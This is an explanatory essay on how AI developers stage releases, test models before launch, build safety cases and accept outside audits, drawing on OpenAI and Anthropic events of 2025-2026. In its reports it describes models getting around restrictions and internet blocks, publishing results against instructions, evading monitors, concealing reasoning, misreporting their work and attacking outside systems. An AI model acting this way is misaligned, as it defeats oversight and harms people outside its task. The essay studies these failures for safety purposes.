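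Updates to ChatGPT next go through a small A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All of these measure what people like, and the overly flattering update of 2025 did well on them. OpenAI has since planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers give direct feedback before launch.

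If the results are good, the developer begins a staged release. Astra went first to a limited set of business customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described this as a way to let them deal with weaknesses in their security. Within days, individual subscribers were to get a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited release would also give OpenAI time to expand its computing capacity, because Astra was a very large model. A slow release is therefore weak evidence that a company is using the time to look for failures.

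Throughout the release, the developer reads users' reports and monitors the system automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that appears unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action before it continues. When a fault affects the whole system, the developer can roll back to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in 2025. A quicker but partial remedy is to change the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Afterwards, the developer turns the failure into a test for later versions, so the same fault should not reach users again.

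To see what the stages achieve, suppose that a service answers 40 million health questions a day and, as in the earlier example, gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 responses. Suppose also that users recognise and report one in 100 of these replies, and that the developer needs three days after the first report to confirm the fault and roll back.

| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% of users |
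|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies per day | 400 | 4 |
| Average number up to the first report | 100 | 100 |
| Time this takes | 6 hours | 25 days |
| Further replies before the rollback | 1,200 | 12 |

The smaller release reduces the total from about 1,300 dangerous replies to about 112. All of the reduction comes after the first report, because a small release does not make the fault more noticeable. The developer also has to wait long enough for someone to report the fault. If it extends the release to everyone after a week, the small group will have received about 28 dangerous replies, and there is a 75% chance that nobody will have reported any of them.

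Some critics see little difference between what OpenAI does and shipping a product and waiting for complaints, which is also a way of learning from users. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that the company's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus called the 2025 statement an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first making sure it was safe.

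In a disciplined release, the developer decides in advance who gets the system first, what it will measure, which results would stop the release and how it would restore the old version. A firm that waits for complaints has decided none of this, and it hears only from people who realise something went wrong and take the trouble to write. The decision about stopping matters most, because the stages are only a launch schedule if no result could interrupt them.

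### A failure that the tests had missed

The strongest case for iterative deployment comes from a model that OpenAI had released only to its own staff. OpenAI designed the model to work on a single problem for very long periods without help, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what happened when staff began to use it.

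Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case it published its results outside the company, despite instructions to report them only internally. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards were also of limited use because many checked one action at a time, and a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

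OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards:

- It developed new tests from the failures that staff had observed.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been worse at.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

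OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Limited use exposed a kind of failure that existing tests had missed, the company could still withdraw the model, and the failures led to better tests before more people had access.

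The account comes from OpenAI, whose method it defends. The company decided which failures were serious and published no misbehaviour rate from before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the model became. The replays were also inexact because the model does not behave the same way every time.

A bigger limitation is that the users were OpenAI's own staff. Many of them could presumably recognise odd behaviour by an AI agent and knew whom to tell, and the company was monitoring their use of the model. A member of the public might not notice anything wrong. The episode is therefore strong evidence for a period of limited, closely monitored use, but much weaker evidence for learning from the public. It could even be a reason for developers to keep new models in-house for longer. Keeping this one in-house did not contain every effect, however, since other people had already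 used the published results by the time OpenAI withdrew them.

### What has to be true for the method to work

Iterative deployment makes later systems safer only if each step is small, failures are visible, harm is reversible, and lessons from one model apply to the next. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI alignment, describes the method as trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating until the design works. The essay says this method succeeds in most technical fields, and examines how it can fail.

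Gradual release fails if nobody notices the problem. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have needed decades to reveal how it harmed people. Attempts to fix problems can also hide them. The essay describes an imaginary software executive who rewards his developers when fewer error messages appear on his screen. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, but it keeps failing. Training a model on people's approval could similarly correct the faults they notice and favour those they overlook.

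The same danger applies to tests built from past failures if developers also train the model to pass them, because a good result may then mean only that the model has learned the test. Developers can reduce this danger by writing some tests after training has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, identifies which alignment tests the company wrote after training.

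Reversibility is easier to judge, because a rollback changes the system's future behavior but cannot undo actions people have already taken on its advice.

The other two conditions, small steps and lessons that carry over, have attracted more specific criticism. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases new versions very often, with minor changes between them. He noted that some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from anything it had released before, and he did not find its assurances on this point convincing. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warned that many risks had not yet emerged but could emerge quickly, because AI's limitations are no longer stable and well understood.

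The example of Astra supports the critics' argument. OpenAI called the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities", and it was the first to reach the level that the company's rules classify as Critical. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Experience with less capable models may be a poor guide to a model with these abilities.

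OpenAI has responded by restricting releases when the risk is greater. In a 2025 statement, it acknowledged that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, and suggested limiting such a model to trusted users or releasing only tools that the model had helped to develop. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. Limiting the number of people exposed is reasonable, but it does not make the new model any more like its predecessor, so it does little to restore the assumption that experience with the old model will apply to the new one.

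In November 2026, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published an essay on keeping people in control of AI. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay proposed that developers should have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thought the most promising basis for the thresholds was *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. Developers would have to make progress gradual enough for safeguards to keep up, rather than just observe that it was gradual. However, perplexity measures general ability, and a model could improve steadily on it while suddenly acquiring a particular dangerous skill.

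The long-running model suggests that lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI had learned from earlier models how to test and supervise shorter tasks, but this did not prepare it for a model that worked for longer. Astra presents a similar problem. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, and Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors as a test. A safeguard refined on one model may therefore work less well on the next.

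In 2025 OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and said that it would keep measuring. Some lessons do seem to have transferred. After AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems, OpenAI built a simulation with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack them when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, Astra's behaviour also led to about half as many warnings of serious misconduct. These results are encouraging, though OpenAI measured them itself and ran the decoy test without its production safeguards. OpenAI also cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

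### Iteration applied to safety rules

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends "early release and iteration" for risk-management practices, which is different from arguing that AI products should be released early. His examples are *if-then commitments*, under which a company promises particular safeguards if its models develop particular dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published rules of this kind and described them as preliminary.

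Karnofsky contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents. Nobody can do this for AI yet, partly because some of the worrying systems have not been built, and he thinks mature methods could take decades. A company that waited for them would have no rules in the meantime. He would prefer it to publish imperfect rules now and revise them often. He suggests critics pay less attention to how rigorous the rules are and more to how often companies improve them. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

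Karnofsky's argument does not depend on gradual progress. If dangerous abilities may appear suddenly, a company has even more reason to set some rules beforehand. A bad rule also harms no one directly, although it may allow a harmful product through. One can therefore accept everything he says about rules and still object to trying out products on the public.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, says that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that the commitments didn't have to be ironclad to do this. Companies still had to find out what their models could do. A promise to add safeguards once a model can help someone make a biological weapon has no effect until somebody tests the model for that ability, and it would be dangerous to discover it through users after release.

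## The case for testing before release

Almost everyone would want to find out whether an AI system can help plan an attack before someone uses it for one. Supporters of testing before release apply the same reasoning to more ordinary failures. They want the developer to look for such failures before anyone depends on the system, and to delay its release until they are rare enough.

Part of the case for testing before release is about consent. A volunteer in a drug trial hears about the risks, signs a form and may leave at any time. ChatGPT users accept the terms of service, but they usually don't know whether they are in an A/B test. OpenAI did not announce the overly flattering update of April 2025 because it expected the change to be subtle. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its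 safeguards. In his motion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he supported the request by saying that OpenAI admits it provides "a service without fully knowing how it works".

A criminal may use an AI system against people who have never used it and never agreed to its risks. Their lack of consent also limits how developers may test the system, because a test can harm them too. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2026 were taking a test at the time. A test is safe for outsiders only if the model cannot reach them, and OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training.

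Some harms also cannot be undone. Rolling back a model does not retrieve a computer virus or a recipe for a pathogen that a user has already copied. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the dangerous abilities that the company prepares for in advance, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

Finally, launching a model gives its developer reasons not to withdraw it. Holding a model back before launch means a delay, but withdrawing it after customers have built it into their work means admitting a fault and perhaps losing them to a competitor. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Such pressure does not always prevent a withdrawal, since OpenAI began to roll back the flattering update four days after its release started.

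### What drugs and aircraft have in common with AI

Other industries already have to prove their products safe before selling them. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the following year required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Today a company typically tries a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, and a regulator reviews the results before doctors may prescribe it. An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets published requirements. For example, the wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

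In both industries, the maker has to prove its case, and someone else decides whether it has. Neither rule requires anyone to understand the product completely. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, such as lithium, London's example.

But a drug trial tests one substance, at stated doses, against one condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use to certify. A chatbot that gives sound advice about salt may still draft a bad contract. AI models also change much faster than drugs. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned a successor for October and released a different one in November. A large drug trial can take years, and a model tested for that long would be obsolete by the end.

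Developers avoid the first difficulty by testing for particular dangers instead of fitness for a particular use. They check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it deceives the person it works for. This is sensible, but it covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because trials can miss rare ones. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will miss it about three times in four.

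### How OpenAI reviews a release

The flattering update went through OpenAI's whole review, and the company afterwards described each step.

OpenAI starts by testing a model on fixed question sets, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and conversation. These tests are easy to repeat, so the company can compare versions, and it treats the scores as a rough measure of how useful the model will be. Poor results on separate safety tests can block a launch. In 2025 the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

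In one set of safety tests, testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests and Astra refused 91.5%, but it gives no pass mark. In another set, an automatic reviewer rejects an action the model tries to take. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer way, and fails if it tries nearly the same action again or gets around the reviewer.

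A fixed set of test problems loses its value if the model has seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been exposed to those flaws before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

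OpenAI's experts also spend a long time talking to each new model, in sessions they call "vibe checks". These have no pass mark, but an expert can notice a fault that no test covers. In April 2025 some of them said that the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, its other results looked good, and the users in its A/B test liked the new version. The company gave the users' response more weight than the experts' concerns and launched the update.

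The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on such ratings, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse.

Testers had noticed something before the launch, but OpenAI overruled them. This makes the episode weaker proof that only users can find certain failures, though people often cite it that way. OpenAI has since promised to let deception, unreliability and personality problems block a launch, even if the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for flattery.

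Red teaming is less predictable than a question set because the testers adapt to what the model does. They look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. OpenAI red-teams its models with its own staff, outsiders and other AI models, and tests later versions against the jailbreaks it has already found. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox where it trains new ones. Skilled testers usually find something, so a single success cannot be enough to block a launch, and someone has to judge whether the remaining weaknesses are tolerable.

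### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A well-behaved model may still be dangerous if someone misuses it, so developers also measure the worst harm it could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is at the High level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and at the Critical level if it could create new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

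Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, since a half-hearted attempt would make a dangerous model look safe. Developers' policies commonly call for this, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Specialists tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

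Reaching a threshold delays a launch only until the company decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI took several weeks to decide this about Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, was again rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that the model was also the first OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

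Most everyday failures fall far below these thresholds. Testers would have to find advice that poisons one man, for example, through the safety sets, spot checks or red teaming.

Government institutes run similar tests and have no product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work before its release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside its instructions and completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that Astra may have recognised the simulation.

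OpenAI, by contrast, called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because in the company's own tests it ignored the decoy targets that Sol had often tried to reach. The two results are compatible, since the scenarios differed, but someone who saw only OpenAI's would have thought Astra more likely than Sol to stay within bounds. The institute has no legal power to block a launch, and OpenAI released the model.

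### Safety cases

A model can pass every test and still be unsafe if the tests do not cover what could go wrong. A *safety case* makes such gaps easier to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to developers of the most advanced models, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

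Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent in training will not attack anyone outside the company. The developer might argue that the agent is unlikely to try, that the sandbox would hold if it did, and that a monitor would stop the agent in time if the sandbox failed. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results, red teaming of the sandbox and records of how quickly staff have answered past alerts. A critic can then challenge a specific claim. For example, if the red team used a model much weaker than the agent, the claim about the sandbox has little support, however good the other evidence is.

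OpenAI moved towards this approach in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards good results. During the delay it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The run resumed on 28 August. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should prepare a safety case before using reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

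The proposal sets out what the case should cover:

- Staff and AI agents should check the training tasks, and the grading program should penalise models that cheat.
- The developer should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress.
- It should test the sandbox repeatedly, and keep records of what the agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
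- If no one acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

The last rule would have helped nine days earlier, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

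Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would make named people accountable, though only within the company.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not govern internal use or release. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement, but not enough for much more advanced systems. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even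 if a safeguard stopped it, which seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of alignment test. The first covered honesty about its own work, and the model did not always report accurately to users what it had and hadn't done. The second covered what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model continued with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this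 might be unsafe.

The model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, and this improvement may be connected with these faults. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Press reports attribute the decision to the company without naming who made it. Under OpenAI's previously published procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board oversees the decision. The reports also give no scores, pass mark or number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or fell far short.

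Even so, the cancellation is good evidence that a test can stop a launch. In 2025 OpenAI had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. A year and a half later, a poor result on honesty helped to keep a model from the public, and the company found the fault without any user being harmed. The decision was probably not very expensive, however, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder for OpenAI to cancel a dangerous model that customers loved.

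OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. It planned to look for the cause of the faults and reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains why the company held back the earlier model, but does not say whether the new one stays within its scope.

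### Who marks the tests

The strongest objection to this system is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them, sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has passed. It can also change the rules, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it stopped setting thresholds for persuasion and left the matter to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. Another researcher thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside assessors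 (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but critics complained that the assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised.

Defenders of developers' own tests reply that developers are best placed to run them. A developer can examine a half-trained model, repeat a test thousands of times and correct a fault the same week. The results are also sometimes unflattering to the developer. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and its own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Drug companies and aircraft makers also carry out most of their own tests.

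The comparison with drugs and aircraft holds for running the tests, but in those industries a regulator can refuse approval. Even this protection can fail if the regulator delegates too much. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the American regulator's behalf, and 346 people died in two crashes. So far, the law requires less of AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws OpenAI (2026) has matched its procedures to, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose their own thresholds. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, notes that they left open how the thresholds would be enforced.

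## The case for independent audit

A developer that evaluates its own models also decides how much the public learns about those evaluations. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Dario Amodei, who runs the company, admits in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Nobody can rely on the answers an opaque system gives when questioned, and few outsiders can examine how it works. Customers and regulators therefore depend on what the developer says about its tests and safeguards, but the developer has a large financial interest in being believed. Someone without that interest should check the developer's claims.

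*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders scrutinise company accounts, food and consumer products more rigorously than they scrutinise AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, published it. The paper does not ask developers to publish everything, because some details would help attackers and others mean little to non-experts. An auditor can read these details in confidence and explain their significance to the public.

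The industry accepts part of the case for independent audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which the leading developers set up, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". Most of the disagreement is about who decides when an audit is appropriate, and what the auditor may see and report.

### What an audit adds to a test

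An auditor compares a claim with stated criteria and judges whether the evidence supports it. She may run tests of her own, but she may also find that a sound test doesn't support the claim. For example, GPT-6 Astra's measured refusal rate on requests for hacking help is 91.5%. An auditor would want to know who chose the requests, whether customers got the same version of the model, and what refusal rate the company's rules require, because without a required rate she could not say whether 91.5% was good enough.

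By this standard, much of what outsiders have done for developers is testing rather than auditing. Of the three kinds of outside work OpenAI listed in 2025, only reviews of the company's methods come close to an audit. The other two are independent measurements of dangerous abilities and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field.

Audits also differ in what they examine. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed separate audits of the developer's practices, the model, and each application built on it. An auditor of practices would check, for example, whether OpenAI's staff follow the company's rule on pausing a training run after a serious alert. She would have learned from the logs of 20 September 2026 that they did not always do so. An auditor of the model would examine its abilities and misbehaviour in general. If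 a hospital used the model to extract facts from patients' notes, an auditor of that application would check the extraction on that hospital's notes.

A good result in one of these audits is little evidence of a good result in the others. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its review procedure might have passed the 2025 update that made its model overly flattering.

### What an auditor can conclude from what she sees

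Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses to health questions, and an auditor can only send questions and read the answers. If she sends 300,000 questions and sees no dangerous reply, she can be about 95% confident in the claim, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000 she would have had only a 5% chance of seeing none. But this holds only for questions like hers. If none of them came from someone trying to give up chloride, she still doesn't know whether the chatbot would recommend bromide as a substitute.

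In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers to their questions. Questions cannot cover everything a model might do, and the answers can mislead auditors about how it works and are little help in finding the cause of a fault. With the additional access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to a question alters the probability of a dangerous answer and follow the changes that raise it, which finds failures far faster than guessing. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether a thief or a clever user could still extract knowledge it refuses to share.

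Developers worry that auditors with such access might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues replied that an auditor could work on the developer's computers, or through an interface that runs her calculations without letting her copy the model.

Some evaluators can now see more than a model's answers, but they still don't get its weights. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited chain of thought and use a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks. METR could look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's reasoning, but it still used the model through OpenAI's interface.

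None of this would show an auditor what the company knew. She also needs documents such as training records, internal test results and incident reports. She can then check whether the published misbehaviour rate came from the only test the company ran or from the most flattering of five. She can also compare what the company said it would do with what it did.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, because she cannot get through them. Auditors most need access to people. For example, an auditor could have learnt of the testers' doubts about the flattering update in a short conversation, but might never have found them in the files.

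An auditor who works from an AI company's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effect was small on average.

### How much assurance an audit gives

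An audit can be anything from a week of questions to a year inside the company, so a customer learns very little from the word alone. AVERI proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, roughly as the better outside evaluations do today. At the highest, the auditor would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments would need something like this highest level before they could rely on audits to enforce a treaty. It is still an aim, since nobody offers such a service yet, but the scale makes it harder to present a week of testing as a full inspection.

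OpenAI published principles for outside assessment in September 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the company invites assessors to review its safety cases, check critical safeguards, measure dangerous abilities and investigate serious cases of misalignment. OpenAI wants both sides to agree on clearly defined questions beforehand, and wants access to be proportionate to the question and to respect the law, security and intellectual property. It also asks for competent, independent assessors and open methods.

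Agreeing on questions with the company is sensible because it keeps the assessor from wasting time and gives readers a definite standard for judging the report. But it also lets the company keep a question off the list. AVERI's scale measures how sure an outsider can be of the developer's claims, so an excellent answer to a narrow question may still rank low.

### The arrangements of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026),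 the evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

The negotiations were harder than the essay implied. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic made concessions, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. The evaluators may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the design is off limits because the evaluators may also work for other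 companies, though Anthropic may share it when there is a strong reason.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November his company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six for four months, Transluce has six weeks, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

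The right to publish varies as much as the access:

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
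| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports, with confidential details removed. Anything learnt from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers at least learn that there is a gap.

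Critics think OpenAI has not kept its promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and those from Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said to "imagine being an 'employee'" under such rules. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

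Mowshowitz makes the more telling criticism that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei considered this the first duty of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI has commissioned several worthwhile studies of its models and tests, but no audit of its practices.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their systems, set up internal controls and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. The accord is voluntary, and Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very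 different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

Few laws require independent audits of AI developers so far. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of AI auditors. A registry can show the public who the auditors are, but registration is little evidence that they are competent unless someone checks this first.

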